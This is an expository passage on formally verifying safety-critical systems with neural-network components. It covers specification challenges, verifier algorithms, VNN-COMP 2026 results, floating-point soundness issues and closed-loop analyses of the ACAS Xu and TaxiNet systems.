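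However, the list is short partly because some of its entries are very large. "The hardware works correctly" is one line, but a formal model of the Arm instruction set that Murray and van Oorschot examined runs to about 7,000 lines. Arm's manual leaves the results of some instructions unknown, so they may vary over time, but the model represents every such result by one fixed value. Someone could therefore use the model to prove that an instruction always gives the same unknown result, which is false of real processors. Murray and van Oorschot found this harmless for the isolation properties that researchers had proved with the model, but they had to read its definitions closely to find out.

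A list of what the proofs leave out also helps only if somebody checks the items on it. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot counted more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explains why the proofs don't guarantee this. For the release after 16.0.0, about 17 years after the first proof, the developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed in that release.

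## Why are requirements for learned components hard to formalize?

The developers of seL4 could list what their proof left out because they had first written down what the kernel should do. Avionics and railway engineers also start from a written requirement and trace it to the code that implements it. Developers cannot trace requirements this way in a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training and not from rules that someone wrote. Often, nobody would be able to write those rules.

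Most learned components are *neural networks*. A network passes a list of numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed *weights*, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative sum with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny networks of the same shape, each with inputs a and b. One has only the weights 1, 0 and −1, and computes

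max(a − b, 0) + b

which is always the larger of the two numbers. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to do roughly the same job. But if you work through its weights for −5 and −3, it returns 0.07, when the larger number is −3. A DO-178C reviewer would ask which requirement the 0.33 implements, and nobody could say.

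Suppose training had produced those untidy weights from pairs of positive numbers. The training set would then be a partial specification that gives the right answer for each pair it contains but none for negative numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to this shift from requirements to data.

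The examples can also be wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model for allocating care to high-risk patients, whose developers used the cost of each patient's care to represent how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. Kroll and colleagues complain that machine-learning developers have widely abandoned requirements engineering, which in this case could have led someone to ask whether cost was a good measure of need.

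A pedestrian detector receives a grid of pixel values, and nobody knows a formula that is true of exactly those grids that show a pedestrian. Bollig says the same about dogs, and adds that if people could write the definition down, they "probably would not need a neural network anymore". If a computer could evaluate such a formula on any picture, the formula would itself be the detector.

### What people can specify

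*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) says that nobody can specify such a model completely, but recommends writing down conditions that any correct model must meet. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) sorted the conditions that researchers had used into ten classes. The table shows seven of these classes, with robustness split in two.

| Class | Example | Runs needed to show a violation |
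|---|---|---|
| System-level | A moving car always keeps a minimum distance from obstacles | One |
| Input–output relation | If the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q | One |
| Local robustness | No small change to this image changes the answer | One |
| Global robustness | No small change to any image changes the answer | Two |
| Semantic invariance | Shifting a car within the image does not change the answer "car" | Two |
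| Monotonicity | A higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal | Two |
| Fairness | The approval rate is the same whatever the applicant's sex | Many |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training data | Many |

The other three classes cover how thoroughly tests exercise a network, how a network with memory behaves over time, and the learning algorithm itself. Seshia and colleagues call a property a *trace property* if a single run can refute it, and a *hyperproperty* if checking it requires comparing runs. The seL4 confidentiality theorem is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs with different secrets.

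In later slides, Seshia regrouped the classes by whether they concern the whole system, the component or the learning algorithm. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses three groups: geometric properties, which concern the surroundings of known inputs; hyper-properties, which must hold for any input; and domain-specific properties, which depend on what the inputs mean. Here "hyper" refers to the range of inputs, no longer to the number of runs. Only the domain-specific properties concern aircraft or roads.

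How much people can formally specify depends on the component. Controllers with a few physical inputs are fairly easy to specify because each input has a unit. For example, the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu take five measurements, including distance and angle. One property the system's engineers wrote is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This is a partial specification, since a network that always advised a hard left turn would satisfy it.

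A network that approximates a known function or table can have a complete specification. Seshia and colleagues mention networks trained to sort, to which the usual specification of sorting applies unchanged. A network that approximates a collision-avoidance table must give the table's advice at every grid point. Engineers want networks for this task because the table is too large for current certified hardware, so Bollig's remark does not apply here. Werner and colleagues note that networks alone compress the table with some loss, and that a hybrid design called Safety Net restores the correct values. Even an exact copy would repeat the table's mistakes, such as those Jeannin and colleagues found.

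For perception from images, researchers mostly fall back on *local robustness*. If x₀ is a given image and ε the largest change allowed, the property is:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x₀)

Local robustness is still the most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) explains that it stays well defined when specifying the network's function is impractical or impossible. But it is a very weak requirement. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. Requiring robustness around every possible image is no better, because any detector that gives both answers has a boundary where almost identical images get different answers. Only a detector that always gives the same answer would pass. Cordeiro and colleagues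 describe newer versions of the property that allow exceptions near the boundary.

Seshia and colleagues suggest starting from a description of the scene instead, with its cars, pedestrians and positions. A program R renders each scene s as an image, and the property is that similar scenes get similar answers:

s ≈ s′ → f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

In a rendered scene, "pedestrian" has a definition because the scene's creator placed one there. This adds a domain assumption that rendered pictures resemble what a real camera sees.

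They also recommend specifying the whole system when the component defies specification. For automatic braking, with G meaning "at every moment", they write:

G (car moving → distance to obstacle > Δ)

This formula does not depend on pixels, and it is hard to turn into a requirement on the network. Seshia and some of the same colleagues derived constraints on the images from such formulas, but they describe these constraints as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

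Open-ended language models are the hardest case. A specification could forbid certain strings, and a program could check each reply for them, but a paraphrase would pass the check and a harmless quotation might fail it. Robustness to small changes in wording doesn't transfer well either, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Properties of a reply's form are easy to formalize, but requirements such as being true or not helping a poisoner concern its meaning and its effect on the reader.

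### From metres to vectors

Even a controller with two inputs is hard to specify, because engineers state its requirement in metres but the network usually receives *normalized* numbers, which other code has rescaled to a range such as 0 to 1. The translation from metres to these numbers is called an *embedding*. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke et al., 2024) uses the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the network's numbers with proofs about the physical system.

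Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each time step a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. From the current reading x and the previous reading y, the network computes c(x, y), a change in the car's sideways speed. The informal requirement is that the car never leaves the road. The domain assumptions are that the wind never shifts by more than 1 metre per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The network must satisfy:

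|x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 → |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre, so the sensor readings are at most 3.25. If the car repeated its last sideways movement, it would end up at about 2x − y, and the controller adds c(x, y) to that. The property requires the sum to be within 1.25 metres of the centre. A shift in the wind can add 1 metre, and the sensor errors can add 0.75 (x counts twice and y once). The car's distance from the centre therefore stays below 3 metres, so it is still on the road and the same argument applies at the next step.

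The embedding adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8, which turns −3.25 into 0.09375 and 3.25 into 0.90625. If p and q are the normalized readings and v is the network's output, the same property becomes:

0.09375 ≤ p, q ≤ 0.90625 → 2.75 < v + 16p − 8q < 5.25

A road engineer could check the version in metres but would hardly recognize the normalized one. Suppose the car's software mistakenly adds 5 and divides by 10. When the car is 3 metres from the centre, the software sends the network 0.8, which the network has learned to treat as 2.4 metres. A verifier that checks only the network would still prove the normalized property, even though the car might leave the road.

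Vehicle is a language in which the user writes the property once, in metres, together with the embedding. Its compiler uses algebra to eliminate the quantities in metres and produces two queries for Marabou, a tool that searches for network inputs that satisfy given constraints. The first query is for readings in the permitted range that make v + 16p − 8q at least 5.25, and the second is for readings in that range that make it at most 2.75. If Marabou shows that no readings satisfy either query, the property holds. If it finds some, Vehicle converts them back into metres.

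Vehicle then passes the result to Agda, a proof assistant in which Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road with any controller that has the property. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network's file, so that the Agda proof fails if somebody retrains the network. It can use the same text to generate a training objective that penalizes violations, though training on it doesn't guarantee the property. Without such a tool, people write the property separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the three versions agree.

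Daggitt and colleagues proved that Vehicle's translations for training and for Marabou are sound, but they did not prove this for its export to Agda. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and Vehicle treats the network's numbers as exact although real computers round them. The user must also describe the embedding correctly. If the car's software divides by 10 but the Vehicle specification divides by 8, the proof does not apply to that car.

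### Data in place of a specification

Vehicle needs a property to translate, but Daggitt and colleagues say that computer vision and language processing "defy clearly defined correctness criteria". For such components, developers rely instead on data and on an *operational design domain*, the declared conditions under which the component should work. Werner and colleagues explain that in the European aviation regulator's proposals, this domain gives the range and distribution of each operating parameter. Developers use it to select data and check that the data are complete and representative.

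In a specification of the form "if P, then Q", the operational design domain supplies P, and the labels on the data supply Q, one example at a time. P can be exact for collision avoidance, because distances and speeds are numbers, but for a camera it may include "light fog", which is no easier to define over pixels than "pedestrian". Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs a network will receive in use, but that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers instead use small regions around the training examples. A pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume may fall outside all of these regions, even though the specification should cover that case.

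*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed deriving specifications from the training data by studying how the examples are distributed. Such a specification could show that a network had learned its examples badly, but not that the examples themselves were bad, because the network and the specification would both be based on them. The two would therefore lack the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for.

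Data can at least support a number. Kroll and colleagues argue that good test scores and robustness are properties of a component and do not establish the safety of a system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the system's safety target and works down to the network. The example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. A safety analysis of the whole system allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 camera images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6, so a failure takes 7 misses or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is:

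Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This reaches the limit of 0.0002 at m ≈ 0.124 and is about 0.00005 at m = 0.1. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests. By a standard inequality, a 99.9% chance that the measured rate is within 0.012 of the true one takes ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393, independent and representative images.

A miss rate is an average, whereas the proofs in earlier sections covered every input. Suppose one taxi operation in ten happens at night, and the network misses every sign at night and none by day. Its miss rate is 0.1, so it passes. But the system fails in one operation in ten, which is 500 times the limit, because the network misses all 12 images of a sign at night.

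Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and says developers must test the component on realistic sequences. Pai also argues that a component that meets all the derived requirements will meet the safety target, which is true only because the target is one of those requirements. The limit of 0.1 per image is a useful design goal, but the evidence for safety has to come from whole taxi operations. Showing with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs takes about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign without a miss.

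A more detailed operational design domain would help. Developers could list night as a separate condition and require a miss rate of at most 0.1 there too. But they would also need to think of low sun, wet paint and snow, and they might still miss something, as in obstacle analysis. Pai adds that conditions may drift after the tests, and that the derived requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false alarms.

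The sign detector is also an easy case because its failure counts as minor, since pilots look for the signs themselves. Catastrophic failures are limited to one in a billion flight hours, and by the same calculation, meeting that limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

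## What can be proved about a neural network?

If a network has a formal specification, developers can attempt a proof that covers every input in a region, instead of estimating an error rate from samples. Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The statement to prove is:

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

For a collision-avoidance network, X might contain every situation in which an intruder is close and on a collision course, and Y every output except "clear of conflict". For local robustness, X contains the images that differ from a given image by at most ε, and Y contains the outputs that give the same answer as the network gives for that image.

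Tests cannot cover even a small X of this kind. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may change by at most 2, X can contain 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. A *verifier* is a program that tries to decide the question for all of them at once. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier *sound* if every property it confirms is true, and *complete* if it confirms every true property.

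### Searching for a counterexample

The following network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Researchers call the function max(0, z) a *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit. A unit is *active* if it passes its sum on unchanged, and *inactive* if it replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 3. One way to prove it is to look for a counterexample in each combination of active and inactive units:

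- If both units are active, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only h₁ is active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If only h₂ is active, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If neither is active, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and the specification holds. Each case was easy because the network reduces to a linear formula once we know which units are active. But the number of cases doubles with each added unit, and a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

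*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear constraints. It gives each unit one variable for the sum going in and another for the value coming out. It first searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints, without requiring each unit's two variables to match, and then repairs the mismatches.

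Suppose Reluplex is looking for an input with y ≥ 3. It might begin with both inputs at 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. These add up to 3, but h₁ should be 0 for those inputs. Setting both inputs to 1 makes h₁ = 2 correct, but now h₂ should be 0. For both values to be correct, x₁ would have to be 1.5, which is out of range. If repairs like these neither find a valid input nor show that none exists, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where a unit is active and one where it is inactive.

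Katz and colleagues report that, in their experiments, many units never needed such a split. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and there may not be one.

### Bounds and branches

*Bound propagation* calculates a range for each unit from the ranges in the layer before it. The resulting interval bounds are sound but incomplete. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but doesn't prove that y ≤ 3. It includes the case where both units equal 2, which is impossible because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

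Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with this line gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves the specification at almost no cost, but it could not prove y ≤ 2.5, which is also true.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on max(0, z). Using the same line for both units gives y ≥ 2αx₁, which is at least −2α. The choice α = 1 gives a lower bound of −2, while α = 0 gives 0, the exact minimum. In a large network, the best slope differs from unit to unit, so the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes in small steps to improve the bound.

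*Branch-and-bound* combines such bounds with splitting. To prove y ≤ 2.5, a verifier might split on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, then y = h₂, which is at most 2, so there is no need to ask whether h₂ is active. If h₁ is active, the straight line for h₂ gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3

That is still too high, so the verifier splits this branch on h₂ and gets 2x₁ in one half and x₁ + x₂ in the other, both at most 2. It needed three cases instead of four. In larger networks, one good bound can remove a very large number of cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to using the condition that created a branch, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, to compute the bounds in that branch.

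### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. The output with the lowest score becomes the advisory. Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

The benchmark has ten properties. One type requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away, and another forbids that advisory when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Such properties cover whole ranges of distance, speed and angle rather than small neighbourhoods around individual examples. But each concerns a single advisory, not the encounter that follows.

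*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition, held every year since 2020, checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the individual times. PyRAT, a French verifier, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Faster hardware explains some of the progress since 2017, because most of the verifiers now use graphics processors.

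The three verifiers proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Those 47 don't show that an aircraft would have been in danger, because the networks are prototypes and somebody would have to judge whether each network should have the property it was checked for. In a newer set of 50 problems about monotonicity, also on ACAS Xu networks, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the properties, so it is unclear whether the networks are faulty or the properties were never desirable.

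### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The competition's organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
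|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 parameters | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small images | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Certified training | Seven-layer image classifiers | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |

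How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, so most units probably stay in the same state throughout X, leaving few to split. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their problems. A transformer multiplies values that all depend on the input, so it is not linear even when the state of every ReLU is known. The people who built the benchmark had already cut these transformers down to two or three layers and replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one.

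The percentages apply to the chosen problems, not to networks in general. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify and those for which an attack had found a counterexample. In the certified-training benchmark, 18 of the 60 problems came from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. An ordinary set of images would give higher percentages.

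The leading verifiers used to have different strengths. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that they complemented each other and that none was consistently best, and it found the same in the 2022 competition. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, or tied for the most, in nearly every main-track benchmark. Vibecheck was close behind, with 3,108 problems solved. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

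All these networks are far smaller than current general-purpose models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many as VGG16 and 2.3 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The comparison with the vision transformer is more informative because GPT-3 is also a transformer. Even if a verifier were fast enough for GPT-3, someone would still have to specify a property for it to prove.

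### What a certificate covers

Local robustness is a guarantee about inputs that differ from one given input by no more than a small limit. A proof for a photograph of a pedestrian covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person. It almost certainly does not cover another photograph of the same pedestrian taken a second later, because even moving the picture one pixel to the left usually changes many of its values by far more than the limit.

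Some benchmarks replace arbitrary changes to pixels with changes in the scene, which are closer to what people care about. MetaRoom, for example, covers slight movements and turns of a robot's camera indoors. The best verifiers solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A network can also be robustly wrong, like the detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image. Researchers can avoid this by requiring the output to match the correct label instead of the network's own answer. This works only for images that somebody has labelled, and it relies on that person being right.

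*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network in the certified-training benchmark, which researchers trained to make such proofs easier, classifies 83.5% of 10,000 small test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 66.0% when each colour value may change by up to 2 out of 255. Training a network of the same design for a limit of 8 out of 255 led to many more mistakes on unaltered images. Its ordinary accuracy is 57.2%, and its certified accuracy at that limit is 35.5%.

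Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. A wider version of the first network is slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.3%. The wider network may still be just as robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 1,433 images for it and on only 658 for the first network. The 775 additional timeouts could account for the entire 576-image gap in certified accuracy.

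A failed proof can also mislead, by making a network seem less safe than it is in practice. In the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 problems, and no tool completed a proof. These counterexamples are real inputs on which the network misclassifies a sign, but each may need a particular pattern of tiny changes across thousands of pixels. An attacker could create that pattern, but rain might never do so, so the counterexamples matter more if the requirement concerns attacks than if it concerns weather.

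The sentence-classification benchmark has a similar weakness. Its sentences are questions to a chatbot, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies them. The researchers produced variants of each sentence, with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the variants. Verifiers proved that the network classifies every point correctly in 418 of the boxes, and found a misclassified point in each of the other 662.

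Some of those misclassified points may not correspond to any sentence, and those do no harm. But a paraphrase that nobody thought of may lie outside a proved box. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced them, which is another case of the embedding gap.

The strongest certificates are for small controllers. The *cersyve* benchmark contains networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for standard control tasks. Its properties must hold for every state in the controller's range, so they don't require a list of examples. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and finding counterexamples to the other six. Such properties are fairly easy to write because the controllers have only two to six state variables.

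### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round them. The following network shows what can go wrong:

h = max(0, x + 100,000,000)

y = h − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, y = x for every positive x. The property "if x is between 1 and 3, y is at least 1" is therefore true, and a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic will prove it. But near 100 million, the common 32-bit number format can store only multiples of 8, so for these values of x the computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, and y is 0.

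Ordinary networks rarely have such weights, but the problem also arises outside contrived cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a pretrained network that violated a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues targeted a complete verifier too, in *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*. Both complete verifiers used algorithms that are complete in theory, but their implementations were unsound.

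Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations. A conservative verifier widens every bound by the largest error that rounding could cause. PyRAT's developers say it does this soundly on ordinary processors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) attempts to certify robustness for the rounded calculation itself.

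Rounding also depends on the order of the additions. In the 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get different outputs from the same network. Developers who prove a property for one machine have to show separately that it holds on the machine they install in the aircraft.

The competition's rules had to change for similar reasons. Its organizers used to accept a counterexample that exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One verifier could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside X, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within X. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, and only an exact violation of the property can overturn another tool's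 proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that a borderline case might still give a different result on another system.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck gave none, although an AI tool wrote its code. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94 and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer traced poor results to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so most of these faulty answers were probably not false proofs.

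False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, a verifier from Sydney, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks, though it had given ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. ACT may have been better at transformers, but the benchmark's builders had removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

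Researchers have therefore built problems with known answers. In the 2025 version of the SoundnessBench benchmark, every problem had a hidden counterexample that standard attacks were unlikely to find. Kaulen and colleagues note that a verifier reporting a proof for any of these problems probably had a bug.

A more direct remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For y ≤ 2.5 in the earlier example, the proof would list the three branches and give a short calculation for each. In the branch where both units are active, y = 2x₁, so a counterexample would need x₁ > 1.25, but x₁ is at most 1. The checker would confirm that the branches cover every case and that each calculation is correct, much as Isabelle/HOL checks the steps of the seL4 proof. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its organizers call them a long-term goal.

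## Can a system with a learned component be proved safe?

The proofs in the previous section cover a single use of a network. But people care about what the whole system does over time, which is often easier to specify. For collision avoidance, the requirement can be that two aircraft at the same height are never within 500 feet of each other, without defining which advisory is right in each situation.

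The difficulty is in the proof. Each advisory turns the aircraft, the turn changes what the sensors measure, and the measurements are the network's next input. Engineers call this a *closed loop*, and a proof needs a model of every part of it. If s is the state of the world, h the sensors, u the network and F the way the aircraft move, then:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, u(h(sₜ)))

The requirement is that the system never reaches a collision state from a permitted starting state. Of the three functions, only u is a file that a verifier can read. F and h describe the world, so they are domain assumptions.

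### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Verifiers had already proved many properties of the networks alone. Once a second, one of the networks issues an advisory to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter begins just outside the networks' range of 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles.

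Bak and Tran did not calculate bounds inside the networks. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a grid before passing it to a network, so that they could simply run the network on every possible input. Then they worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading and last advisory. Their first attempt had 1,267,200 sets.
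2. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on every grid point in that earlier set, and kept only the points where a network would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no points were left, which rules out the collision, or until the aircraft were out of range, which means that the networks can lead them from a permitted start into a collision.

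Because rounding changes the system, they replayed each collision with the original networks, and used a finer grid if it disappeared.

Bak and Tran usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turn it back. A third takes 159 seconds and ends with the advice switching from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and they suspect that the jump caused the collision.

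The collisions in these prototypes don't contradict the component proofs. A network can order a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, as one of the properties requires, and still cause a collision, because the property doesn't cover the aircraft's speed or the advice a second later. These collisions are little evidence about any system in service, but they show that a list of reasonable component properties can omit the system's purpose, which is to prevent collisions.

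Random simulation would have been a poor substitute because it rarely produced collisions. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same height, and usually none when their heights were converging.

They also proved that the rounded system never has a collision under narrower conditions, when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, slightly below that range, they found a collision with the original networks. The proof checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the proof to continuous time. The proof also applies only to networks with rounded inputs. A developer could install the rounding in the aircraft, and Bak and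 Tran suggest that this might help with certification, since the networks would then behave like a large lookup table, which is what they were meant to replace.

### Replacing the camera

Bak and Tran could assume perfect sensors because the inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are a few physical measurements. For a network that takes camera images, h would have to be a formula for the image at every position, in any light and weather. Nobody has such a formula, so researchers use something simpler in its place.

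TaxiNet is a network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways. It uses a colour image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided positions into five classes and headings into three, and counted how TaxiNet classified 11,108 labelled images. The aircraft was pointing straight ahead in 7,035 of them, and TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 4,748 of those, so the table gives a correct answer for that heading a probability of 0.675. A model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35° from the taxiway's direction, within a given number of steps.

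Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. According to the table, TaxiNet reports "on the line" with probability 0.339 and "pointing left" with probability 0.107. If it makes both mistakes, the controller steers further right, which the model counts as exceeding 35°. The probability of this is 0.339 × 0.107, or about 3.6%, each time the aircraft is in this state. The figure is so high partly because the model has only three classes of heading, so a second turn in the same direction already counts as a failure.

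The calculation is exact, but all its probabilities come from the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that this requires the images to be a representative sample and conditions in use to stay as they were in the data. The aircraft was pointing left in 2,101 images, and TaxiNet never reported that it was pointing right, so the table has a zero for this mistake and it cannot happen in the model. With 95% confidence, the images show only that it happens less than about once in 700 times. The researchers calculated confidence intervals only for four steps, and they left out transitions that never occurred in the data.

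They also added a guard that checks inside the network for signs that its estimate is wrong. The guard rejects 17.9% of the images. The system takes another picture after a rejection and aborts after ten in a row. If the rejections were independent, as the model assumes, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart show the same taxiway in the same light, so whatever caused the first rejection may well cause the next nine. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by building separate tables from bright and dark images. With a single table, the model lets the light change at every step instead of staying dark.

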